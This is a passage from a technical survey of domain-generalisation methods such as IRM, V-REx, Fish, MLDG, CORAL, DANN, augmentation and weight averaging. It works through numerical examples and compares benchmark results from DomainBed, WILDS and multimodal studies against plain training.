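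The weights λ_e must add up to 1, but a negative λ_min allows some of them to be negative, so the weighted sum can go beyond the observed range. In the coloured digits, the colour rule has an error rate of 10% in one environment and 20% in the other. Weights of −1 and 2 give 2 × 20 − 10, or 30%, which is worse than the shape rule's 25%. Weights of −7 and 8 give 90%, which is the colour rule's error rate in the test environment.

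An older method, group distributionally robust optimisation, allows only weights between 0 and 1. The worst error from predicting by colour is then 20%, which is still lower than the error from predicting by shape. In the experiment, this method scored 22.3% in the test environment.

The second version, V-REx, is simpler to train. It adds a penalty on the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_e R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\ldots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

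The predictor 0.7 × colour has losses of 0.185 and 0.325, with a variance of 0.0049. The shape predictor's losses are equal, so their variance is zero. On the real pictures, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test environment, but it used settings from the IRM experiment, so this score also depended on test labels.

Equal losses are the wrong target when some environments are harder than others. Suppose one camera has a scratched lens and nobody could identify more than 70% of its pictures, while 95% is possible at another. V-REx can then equalise the losses by making the classifier worse on the good camera's pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this and reports that IRM did better when the amount of noise differed between environments, but REx did better when the mix of digits or colours also changed. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues,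 2020) uses the square root of the variance in the penalty instead, to give it a firmer theoretical basis and a principled way of setting its weight.

### Objections to IRM, and replies

The first objection is that IRM may need many more environments than are available. For example, pictures from two source cameras might have two background features, "water" and "brightness". In hippopotamus pictures, the features average 3 and 1 at the first camera, and 1 and 3 at the second. In zebra pictures the averages have the opposite signs, and the random spread is the same everywhere. Each feature's averages differ between the cameras, so IRM would reject either feature alone. But it would accept their sum, which averages 4 for hippopotamuses and −4 for zebras at both cameras. At a new camera where both averages have changed sign, the sum would indicate the wrong animal. A third source camera with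 hippopotamus averages of 2 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same average at all three.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version for linear representations. IRM's best solution is the truly invariant one only if source environments outnumber the features that vary between environments. With fewer environments, some combination of unstable features can meet IRM's condition and lower the training loss. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, and hospital images could easily vary in more than three ways.

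Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a worse result for IRM with non-linear networks. They construct a network that uses only stable features on pictures close to the training data and all features everywhere else. It uses only stable features on almost every training picture, so the penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it uses all features on almost every picture and behaves as if plain training had produced it. If the unstable features then indicate the wrong class, its accuracy can be close to zero. The same argument applies to REx and several similar objectives. The proof shows that these objectives allow such a network, not that ordinary training would find one.

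Kamath and colleagues found a different fault, in the step from IRM to IRMv1. They kept the two-number problem but lowered the random label flips from 25% to 10% and set the colour mismatches to 20% and 25%, which makes shape the stronger clue. Yet the IRMv1 solution for a very large λ relies on colour more than plain training does. It predicts 0.956 when shape and colour agree, and 0.294 in favour of shape when they conflict. The correct values are 0.946 and 0.385 in the first environment and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second. In both environments, the first prediction is too high and the second too low. IRMv1 doesn't detect this because it tests only whether rescaling all predictions together would help, and the two errors cancel in that test.

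When the colour mismatch rate rises to 90%, this predictor's loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for a pure shape predictor. All three predictors still choose the class that the shape suggests, so the damage in this example is to confidence, not accuracy. Adding training environments does not help if their mismatch rates all stay below 28%. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that such failures occur when fewer than about 14.6% of the labels are flipped. The original coloured digits, with 25% of labels flipped, are outside that range.

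A variance penalty would penalise this particular false solution, because the solution's losses in the two training environments are 0.15 and 0.17, while the shape predictor's loss is 0.18 in both. Combining penalties can therefore exclude some false solutions that a single penalty would allow, though Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the variance penalty also allows some.

Limited data make matters worse, because in a finite sample even the relation between shape and label differs slightly between environments, so exact invariance may leave only a predictor that ignores the picture. When Kamath and colleagues changed the noise rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, the exact linear version of IRM produced such a predictor. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, similarly found that small changes in the best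 predictor can make IRMv1 unstable and sometimes worse than plain training. One remedy is to require only approximate invariance, which *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyses.

Many environments are not always necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs a number of environments roughly proportional to the size of the input, but they called it pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues confirm this for the two-number problem, where any two different environments identify all the invariant predictors. They extend the result to almost any pair of environments from certain smoothly varying families, provided that the final classifier can be any function and there are finitely many possible inputs. This is compatible with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which assumes continuous features and linear classifiers.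 The number of environments needed therefore depends on how they vary, which a team cannot fully check with source data alone. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a causal method for non-linear features that performed almost as well as the grey-digit network on the coloured digits, which are also an artificial test.

Arjovsky and colleagues concede, perhaps most damagingly for IRM, that plain training on enough varied data can find an invariant rule without a penalty if some classifier in the network's range makes no errors. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the right label for a given picture tends to be the same everywhere. The coloured digits are designed to exclude this possibility by randomly flipping some labels. Without the flips, shape would always predict the label and colour would not, so a classifier that used shape would have the lowest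 training error. IRM has more to offer when the label contains information that the picture lacks, such as a biopsy result attached to an X-ray, or when there are too few data to separate the animal from its background.

### Matching the same object

Another causal approach compares pictures of the same thing. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, assume that each picture comes from an *object*, such as one particular zebra, and from an environment that affects only features irrelevant to the class. Two pictures of one object should then have the same representation wherever they come from. The objective adds the distance between matched pictures to the usual loss:

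$$\sum_e R^e(h\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{(x,x')\ \text{same object}}\big\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big\|^2$$

Here h is the final classifier, and x and x′ come from different environments. With camera traps, a matched pair could be two photographs of one zebra from different cameras, or a clear photograph and a copy with artificial fog. Each training update moves the network's representations of the two photographs closer together while keeping them useful for identifying the species.

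Most datasets do not record which pictures show the same object. MatchDG therefore starts with random pairs from the same class, learns a representation that brings each pair together and pushes other classes away, uses it to find new nearest neighbours, and repeats. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where the true matches are known, more than half of the ten closest matches were correct.

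The method depends on those matches. If it pairs a plains zebra with a mountain zebra, it may erase a difference that matters elsewhere. Artificial copies protect only against the changes they simulate. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that data of this kind cannot uniquely identify the causal features, even when the objects are known, so matching narrows the choice of representation but doesn't guarantee the right one.

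*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) instead builds the causes of a picture into the network. Its model generates a picture from its class, a manipulation such as a shift, and remaining factors such as handwriting style, and it classifies by working backwards from the picture to the class. This relies on the assumed causal structure being correct. Part of the model can also be fine-tuned on unlabelled test pictures. That fine-tuning gave much of the improvement on shifted digits, so those results used target inputs.

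### Gradient agreement: Fish and gradient surgery

A *gradient* lists how the loss would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Gradient-based methods rely on the assumption that an update reflects a stable pattern if it helps in all source environments, and a pattern specific to certain environments if it helps in some and hurts in others.

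Fish, the method of *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), rewards agreement between gradients. Let G_i be the average gradient in environment i and K the number of environments. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}G_i(\theta)\cdot G_j(\theta)$$

The product G_i · G_j is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they conflict. Maximising it directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive in a large network. Fish avoids this in three steps:

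1. Copy the current weights θ to θ̃.
2. Update θ̃ on a batch from one environment, then on a batch from the next, until every environment has had a turn.
3. Move θ part of the way towards θ̃.

The order of the updates matters because the second gradient is computed after the first step has changed the weights. With step size α and second-derivative matrix H₂, the second gradient is approximately G₂ − αH₂G₁. Averaged over both orders, the extra terms move the weights in the direction that increases G₁ · G₂. Updating on one environment at a time therefore approximates the objective, even though it looks like ordinary training.

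*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* tracked the normalised gradient products on one synthetic dataset and five *WILDS* datasets, and on all six they ended higher under Fish than under plain training. Fish therefore increases gradient agreement as intended, but this measurement alone doesn't show that agreement improves accuracy in a new environment. Without normalisation, the product also grows with the length of the gradients, and long gradients usually mean a poor fit, so a large γ can interfere with learning the task.

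*Gradient surgery* changes the update itself. *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021) compares the environments' gradients weight by weight and keeps a component only if its sign is the same in all of them. Suppose that three cameras give these values:

| Weight | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 | Update uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
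| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

One version sets the conflicting component to zero, as here, and another replaces it with a random value. Adding environments makes the rule stricter. If a useful component has the right sign in 90% of batches, its sign will match across ten independent environments only about 35% of the time.

The coloured digits show a deeper weakness of surgery. Let the prediction be a × shape + b × colour, starting from a = b = 0. The gradient for (a, b) is (−0.5, −0.8) in the first training environment and (−0.5, −0.6) in the second. The signs match across environments, so surgery lets both weights grow. It starts to discard colour's component only when b is large enough for the second environment but still too small for the first. With small steps, training stops at about a = 0.30 and b = 0.51, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 under plain training. The prediction still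 follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, so accuracy in the test environment stays at 10%. Sign agreement tests whether relying more on a clue would help in both environments, whereas IRM tests whether the same amount of reliance is best in both.

Other methods compare different properties of the gradients. *Fishr* measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment and encourages this variance to match across environments. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives these methods a shared causal justification. A predictor that is invariant in a strong enough sense has matching gradients across environments, so encouraging a match should encourage invariance. But gradients can also match when the predictor relies on a shortcut that all the source environments share, as in the coloured digits example. *Domain-Generalization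 to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) matches the gradient at the current weights to the gradient at slightly altered weights, instead of comparing environments.

### Meta-learning: practising on held-out environments

Meta-learning methods simulate deployment during training. They hold out some source environments, train the network on the others, and adjust it according to how well it then performs on the held-out ones. The assumption is that the change from one group of source environments to another resembles the change from source to target.

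The standard example is MLDG, short for meta-learning for domain generalisation. At each step it splits the source environments into two groups. Let F(θ) be the loss on the first group and G(θ) the loss on the second. The objective is

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

The program computes the gradient of F, takes a trial step of size α from θ and measures the second group's loss at the trial weights. It then goes back to θ and makes a real update that lowers both F and that loss. With ten source camera sites, which supply all the labels, it might compute the trial step from seven and test it on the other three, with a new split each time.

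For a small trial step, the second term is approximately

$$G(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

MLDG therefore also rewards agreement between gradients, as *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* observes, and it shares Fish's weakness. In the two-number problem, with the first training environment in F, the second in G and all weights at zero, a trial step with α = 0.5 sets the shape weight to 0.25 and the colour weight to 0.40. The loss in the second environment falls from 0.50 to about 0.28. If the step had changed only the shape weight, the loss would have fallen only to 0.41. Learning colour helps because colour is still right 80% of the time in the second environment. Practice on held-out environments can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in at least one of them.

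MetaReg, which Balaji and others proposed in 2018, uses the same kind of practice to learn a penalty on the final classifier's weights:

$$R_\phi(w)=\sum_i\phi_i\,|w_i|$$

A large penalty weight φ_i discourages the classifier from using feature i. The program takes several penalised training steps on one source environment, measures the loss on another, and adjusts φ so that the same steps would have produced a lower loss there. After many rounds, it fixes φ and trains a new classifier on all the source environments with the learned penalty. Ideally, features that work at one camera but fail at the next end up with high penalties. With only a few source environments, φ may overfit to them.

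Meta-learning can also set the weights of training examples. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (Jain, Suggala and Shenoy, 2024) describes a learned-reweighting method in which a second network gives each training example a weight. The classifier minimises the weighted loss, and the second network adjusts the weights to lower the classifier's loss on a validation set. Jain and colleagues fill that set with examples that are hard for an ordinary classifier. Hard examples worked better than a random set, and easy examples worked worst. Reweighting can give a rare foggy photograph much more influence on training, but it cannot add such photographs if the source data has none.

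All these methods except reweighting need data divided into environments, but many datasets are not divided this way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) create the division themselves in *Meta-Causal Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They train a deliberately biased classifier on features of the surroundings, then search for the split of the images that maximises the IRM objective, so that the relationship between surroundings and class differs strongly between the parts. A meta-learner then trains across the parts. They found that very uneven class mixtures in some parts harmed training, so they added steps to balance them.

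### Aligning representations: CORAL and DANN

Alignment methods assume that a good representation has the same statistical distribution in every environment. If the features contain no information about whether a picture was taken on a dry plain or a river bank, the classifier cannot base its answer on that difference.

CORAL compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let C_i be the matrix for environment i. The objective is

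$$\sum_i R_i(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\big\|C_i-C_j\big\|_F^2$$

where the last term adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries. Suppose that haze at one source camera halves every feature's response. The variances there fall to a quarter, and the penalty rises. The network can lower it by learning features that do not depend on contrast, such as the ratio between two responses. In each training step, a program takes a batch from every environment, computes the matrices and updates the network on the combined loss. CORAL began as a way of adapting to unlabelled target data, but as a generalisation method it compares source environments only.

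DANN, or domain-adversarial neural network, learns what to compare. A second network D, the discriminator, tries to identify the environment from the features, while the main network tries to classify pictures correctly and make D fail:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \max_{D}\ \ R(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{env}}(D\circ\Phi)$$

L_env is the discriminator's loss. A single backward pass can train both networks. The discriminator uses its ordinary gradient, and the program reverses the sign of that gradient before passing it to the feature layers. DANN can remove differences that covariances don't capture, but it requires training two networks with opposing objectives.

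Both methods can do harm when class frequencies differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a class that makes up half of one environment and nine tenths of another. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict the class equally often in both. If it predicts the class half the time, it can be right on at most 60% of the second environment, because it can correctly assign 50% to the common class and only 10% belongs to the rare one. Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, but the arithmetic gives 60%. Species frequencies vary greatly between camera traps, so a classifier with fully aligned features could not be accurate on all of them.

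One natural fix, aligning each class separately so that zebras look alike everywhere and so do hippopotamuses, can also fail. Mahajan and colleagues show this with an example that applies to camera traps. Suppose two species differ only in coat brightness, which is above zero for one and below zero for the other. Each camera adds its own exposure to what it records, and the sky in the picture reveals that exposure.

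| | Exposure | True brightness, pale species | True brightness, dark species | Recorded brightness, pale | Recorded brightness, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source camera 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source camera 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New camera | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The recorded brightness of each species is the same at both source cameras, so it passes the class-by-class alignment test. A threshold of 1.5 separates the species perfectly there. At the new camera, only a quarter of the pale animals exceed 1.5, and accuracy drops to 62.5%. Subtracting the exposure would give 100% accuracy at all three cameras, but the corrected brightness fails the alignment test because each species' true brightness differs between the source cameras.

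Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic task with one simple but unreliable feature and one complex but stable one. In the target environment, plain training scored 57.6%, DANN 53.0%, CORAL 63.1% and a class-by-class version of CORAL 64.7%. Matching examples with the same value of the stable feature scored 77.8%, but this method had an important advantage because it was given information about which source examples shared that value. Several methods' scores also varied by about six points between runs, so the small differences between the other methods mean little.

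### Pre-training as representation learning

Pre-training changes the weights from which fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning then minimises the usual average error on the source data, with no added penalty. This assumes that a broad pre-training collection already contains much of the variation that the source data lack. For example, a network pre-trained on animals in rain, darkness and fog may respond to a zebra's outline in all of those conditions, even if every source photograph was taken on a sunny plain.

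This objective has no term that identifies spurious correlations. The method relies on varied training data to make them less useful, and it fails when the target data also lie outside the broad collection, as infrared or microscope images may. Further training on the source data can also damage the general features. Most experiments with the other methods start from a pre-trained network, so their results usually reflect both the pre-training and the added penalty.

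### The cost of keeping only stable features

Even a perfectly invariant classifier has a ceiling. In the coloured digits it is 75%, although a classifier that knew how colour worked in the test environment could reach 90%. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, prove a general form of this. Let X_s be the stable features, X_u the unstable ones and H_e the uncertainty that remains about the label Y in environment e. If the unstable features carry any extra information there, then

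$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s)$$

MaskGen, a method by Diaz and colleagues, gives a network both the original medical scan and features from a frozen pre-trained network, which change little between scanners. During training it hides some of these inputs at random. The scan's own brightness values are often missing, so the network has to use the stable features. Diaz and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that training cannot settle on a solution that ignores those features. They tested the method on outlining organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans, which is a different task from assigning one class to an image. In their tests, using the stable features alone worked no better than using ordinary scans with heavy artificial variation.

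The inequality compares the best possible classifiers for one environment at a time, and the best classifier can differ between environments. In the coloured digits, the best classifier uses colour one way in training and the opposite way in the test. No training method can learn that reversal from the two training environments, because nothing in them indicates that it will happen.

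## Do generalisation methods beat plain training when no target data are available?

Researchers usually compare generalisation methods with plain training by hiding one environment at a time from the network during training. PACS, a popular dataset, has 9,991 pictures of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on labelled pictures in three of the styles and classifies pictures in the fourth. Researchers repeat this with each style hidden in turn and average the four accuracies. They use Terra Incognita the same way, but its environments are four camera-trap locations, with 24,788 photographs in total.

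### How the choice of settings can leak the answer

The hidden environment has to stay hidden while researchers choose settings, such as the weight λ of a penalty. In the coloured-digits example, suppose the hidden environment is the one where colour usually indicates the wrong class. On held-out source pictures, a network that follows colour scores about 85% and one that follows shape about 75%, so a researcher who chooses settings by source accuracy will choose a penalty too weak to suppress colour. In the hidden environment, the same networks score 10% and 75%, so a researcher who looks at those results will choose a strong penalty. The test would then no longer measure whether the method can detect that colour is unreliable without data from the hidden environment.

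Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured this effect on the coloured digits, averaging over all three choices of hidden environment. IRM and plain training both scored about 52% when settings were chosen on source data, but IRM scored 67.7% and plain training 57.8% when settings were chosen on the hidden environment.

How settings are chosen also matters on real photographs. On Terra Incognita, plain training scored 46.1% with settings chosen on held-out pictures from the source cameras, 41.4% with settings chosen on a held-out source camera, and 53.0% with settings chosen on pictures from the target camera. A new method can therefore appear several points better than plain training only because its developers tuned it with more information.

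### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testing program, DomainBed, to remove such differences. The published version compares 14 methods, including plain training, on seven datasets. For each hidden environment, they tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total.

With settings chosen on held-out source images, plain training averaged 66.6% accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches feature covariances across environments, did best with 67.5%, but no method's advantage over plain training was statistically significant. On four common datasets, carefully tuned plain training averaged 81.9%, about the same as the 81.6% average of the best results previously published for specialised methods on each dataset.

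Network size is part of the explanation. DomainBed mostly uses ResNet-50, while some of the earlier work used the smaller ResNet-18. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised plain training's average by nearly four points, about four times CORAL's advantage over it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings. But in their own results, CORAL beat it by 1.8 points (65.0% against 63.2%) when they chose settings on held-out source environments. They recommend either plain training or CORAL to practitioners.

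A tie with plain training is also hard to interpret. Most of these methods become almost identical to plain training when the weight on their penalty is near zero. A tie may therefore mean that the method does not help, or that tuning set the weight too low for it to have much effect.

### How large the gaps are beside random variation

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reprints DomainBed's averages without error margins. The table restores them for four methods on PACS. IRM is the invariance penalty, and MLDG is the meta-learning method that simulates unseen conditions using held-out source environments.

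| Method | Average accuracy on PACS | Standard error | Difference from plain training | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5% | 0.2 | | |
| IRM | 83.5% | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| MLDG | 84.9% | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.4 |

With three repetitions per method, a difference must be at least about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. CORAL's lead is about twice its standard error and IRM's deficit is about two and a half times its standard error, so neither is significant.

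The standard errors are for averages of three repetitions. Single repetitions vary more, by a factor of √3, so their standard deviation is about 1.7 points for MLDG and 0.5 for CORAL. CORAL's average is 1.3 points higher, but if the variation is roughly normal, a single repetition of MLDG would still beat a single repetition of CORAL about one time in four. A paper that reports one run per method could therefore easily rank the two methods in the wrong order.

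These figures also changed between versions of DomainBed. In the first version, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 84.4% for IRM on PACS, 0.9 points higher than in the published version, and CORAL led plain training by only 0.3 points.

### The *WILDS* comparisons

In PACS, a network trained on photographs and paintings has to recognise sketches, which few deployed classifiers need to do. Koh and colleagues used more realistic shifts to compare plain training with CORAL, IRM and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates on the source environment with the highest loss. The table shows five of their ten datasets, with standard deviations between runs in brackets. In RxRx1, the classifier identifies which genetic change a picture of cells shows, and the test pictures come from new laboratory batches. In CivilComments, the classifier judges whether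 an online comment is toxic, and the score is its accuracy for the demographic group on which it does worst.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 31.0 (1.3) | 70.3 (6.4) | 32.3 (1.3) | 29.9 (0.4) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| CORAL | 32.8 (0.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 31.7 (1.2) | 28.4 (0.3) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | 15.1 (4.9) | 64.2 (8.1) | 30.0 (1.4) | 8.2 (1.1) | 66.3 (2.1) |
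| Group DRO | 23.9 (2.1) | 68.4 (7.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 23.0 (0.3) | 70.0 (2.0) |

Plain training had the highest average on eight of the ten datasets. On Camelyon17, the runs vary too much to rank the methods. On iWildCam and RxRx1, IRM did far worse than plain training, so such penalties can make performance much worse. Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation, because Koh and colleagues chose settings using labelled images from additional shifted environments, which is more help than DomainBed's standard procedure gives.

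The specialised methods clearly beat plain training only on CivilComments, where group DRO gained 14 points. But every demographic group in the CivilComments test also appears in its training data. Group DRO can give more weight to a neglected group because it has labelled examples of that group, whereas it would have none from a camera trap in a new location.

### Augmentation

*Augmentation* means altering training pictures at random while keeping their labels. DomainBed's standard recipe crops and flips pictures, shifts their colours and turns one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. If a program recolours every digit red or green at random, colour agrees with the label only half the time. The shape rule, which is right 75% of the time, then has the lowest training error, so plain training learns it without an invariance penalty.

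This works only if somebody knows which feature to remove. DomainBed uses no augmentation on the digit tasks, because anyone who knows how those datasets were made could use it to cancel the shift. In deployment, using such knowledge is legitimate. A team that expects fog can add artificial fog to its source photographs without any target data, but its guess about the target has to be right.

The benefit of augmentation varies between datasets. In DomainBed, augmentation raised the overall average accuracy of plain training by about half a point. With ResNet-18, accuracy on Terra Incognita rose from 35.0% to 40.0%, while accuracy on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, fell by one point. The networks had been pre-trained on augmented pictures, which probably reduced the effect.

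Wiles and colleagues compared augmentation with many alternatives. They tested 19 methods on six datasets and trained more than 85,000 networks. Four of the datasets show simple objects under controlled conditions, and the others are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The study covers three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute such as colour goes with the label in training but not in the test.
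- **Low-data drift:** some values of an attribute are rare in training but common in the test.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values of an attribute, such as certain hospitals, are absent from training.

Only the last of these fully withholds the target conditions. For the other two, Wiles and colleagues added a varying number of labelled examples of the missing or rare combinations to the training data. A method that does well there may be using a few target-like examples well, which is different from performing well without any.

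For spurious correlations, the best method was learned augmentation with CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one set into the style of another. It is used to change an attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone. If most training hearts are red and most squares are blue, it can produce blue hearts and red squares. For low-data drift, pre-training on ImageNet worked best. For unseen data shifts, pre-training and the standard augmentation used for ImageNet ranked highest overall.

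These rankings did not hold on every dataset. On Camelyon17, the best results for an unseen hospital came from augmentation or DANN, which trains features so that the environment is hard to predict from them. On iWildCam, they came from a vision transformer or an even simpler network. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple-object datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, even though hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Perhaps stain colour also helps to identify tumours, so training a network to ignore it discards useful information.

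Wiles and colleagues conclude that it is possible to improve on plain training, while DomainBed's results are less encouraging. The two studies differ partly because they define plain training differently. DomainBed gives every method a pre-trained network and standard augmentation, so it measures only what a method adds to them. Wiles and colleagues count both as improvements on plain training. The studies largely agree about methods designed to generalise across environments. Wiles and colleagues found that these methods helped in some cases but rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation.

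### Weight averaging

Another way to improve plain training is to average the network's weights over many training steps. SWAD, which Cha and others proposed in 2021, starts averaging when the loss on held-out source data stops falling steadily and ends when that loss begins to rise. If θ_t stands for the weights after step t, the final network uses

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_2-t_1+1}\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\theta_t$$

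Averaging is usually said to help because it leads to a flatter part of the loss surface, where a small shift in the best weights raises the loss less. Suppose that the loss rises as c(θ − θ*)² around the best value θ* of a single weight, and that the best value in a new environment differs by 0.2. Keeping the old weight then raises the loss by 1.0 in a sharp valley with c = 25, but by only 0.04 in a flat valley with c = 1.

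Yeom and colleagues list SWAD at 88.1% on PACS and 50.0% on Terra Incognita, compared with 85.5% and 46.1% for plain training. Across these two datasets plus OfficeHome and VLCS (which combines four photograph collections), SWAD averages 72.0% and plain training 68.9%. This gain of about three points is larger than that of any method in the original DomainBed comparison. Yet SWAD improves plain training without using information about which environment a picture came from or searching for patterns common to all environments.

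### Several shifts at once

Images from a camera at a new site usually show several kinds of shift at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, combined the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues had studied separately. For example, one attribute of a picture might be spuriously correlated with the label while another takes values absent from the source data. They evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of source and target datasets, using more than 100,000 models in total. The algorithms received no target data, although 1% of the source pictures contradicted each spurious correlation.

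Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones, but the effects were not additive. A spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts together, and adding those shifts to it made little further difference. Methods that helped against one kind of shift also tended to help against the others, even when they were designed for only one.

The table gives average accuracies for some of the methods. Jeon and colleagues could vary attributes of the controlled datasets, and the real datasets are iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17. ADA adds training pictures that a program has altered slightly to make them harder to classify.

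| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real, from scratch | Real, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Augmentation (average of four kinds) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| ADA | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

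Pre-training raised every average by about eight points or more. Jeon and colleagues write that simple augmentation did best overall on both synthetic and real data, but on the real datasets this depends on pre-training. Augmentation scored nearly three points below the plain ResNet-18 without pre-training and almost seven points above it with pre-training, but the pre-trained score was only half a point above that of a plain ResNet-50. IRM scored below the plain ResNet-18 in all four columns.

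### Video, sound and vibration

Many systems take more than images as input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested networks that combine several kinds of input. They compared nine methods, including plain training, on 95 tasks and trained 7,402 networks. They ran similar searches for each method's settings, using only source data. They also trained a network directly on labelled target data to estimate the attainable accuracy.

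The table shows four of the comparisons, each with several source environments. EPIC-Kitchens contains actions filmed in different kitchens. HAC contains actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures. The motor dataset combines vibration and sound recorded under different operating conditions. The sentiment task combines three datasets of video, sound and text, each serving as one environment.

| Task | Plain training | Best generalisation method | Trained on labelled target data |
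|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (video, sound and motion) | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| HAC (video, sound and motion) | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over plain training marginal, which fits the one-point gain on sentiment but hardly the eight-point gain on motor faults. Their caution is more convincing when applied to choosing a method, because the best method differs between rows and a team without target labels cannot know in advance which will do best. MBCD, for instance, beat plain training by five points on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound but scored slightly below it on motor faults.

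Even so, three of the methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, beat plain training's average accuracy in all ten comparisons with several source environments, counting each combination of inputs separately. The margins ranged from under half a point to more than eight. The main results are averages of three runs without error margins, so the smallest gains may be chance, but ten wins out of ten are unlikely to be. MOOSA gives the network extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. CMRF looks for flat regions of the loss surface, much as SWAD does. JAT, like DANN, trains features so that the environment is hard to identify from them. Removing differences between environments was therefore only one of several approaches that gave consistent gains.

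Labelled target data made a larger difference than the choice of method in every row of the table. On motor faults, the network trained on labelled target data scored nearly 22 points higher than the best generalisation method. The networks trained on target data had plentiful labels, so their scores are an upper limit for fine-tuning on a small sample.

### The case for generalisation methods

Defenders of generalisation methods can question the tests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that the usual procedure leaks information about the hidden environment in two ways, one of which is pre-training on labelled ImageNet pictures that resemble some of the hidden environments. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer of an ImageNet network gave 67.9% accuracy, while training the whole network on the source data gave 65.5%.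 The ImageNet features evidently mattered more than anything the network learned from the source environments. A method could therefore score well by preserving those features, even if it were poor at finding patterns shared by the source environments.

Information about the hidden environment can also leak through the choice of settings, because researchers may narrow the range in advance to settings they remember working there. On NICO++, whose environments include grass, water and rock, Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings on a single hidden environment raised accuracy by up to 1.3 points. When they chose one group of settings for three hidden environments, the gain fell to 0.7 points. Both gains are similar in size to the differences that DomainBed was meant to measure.

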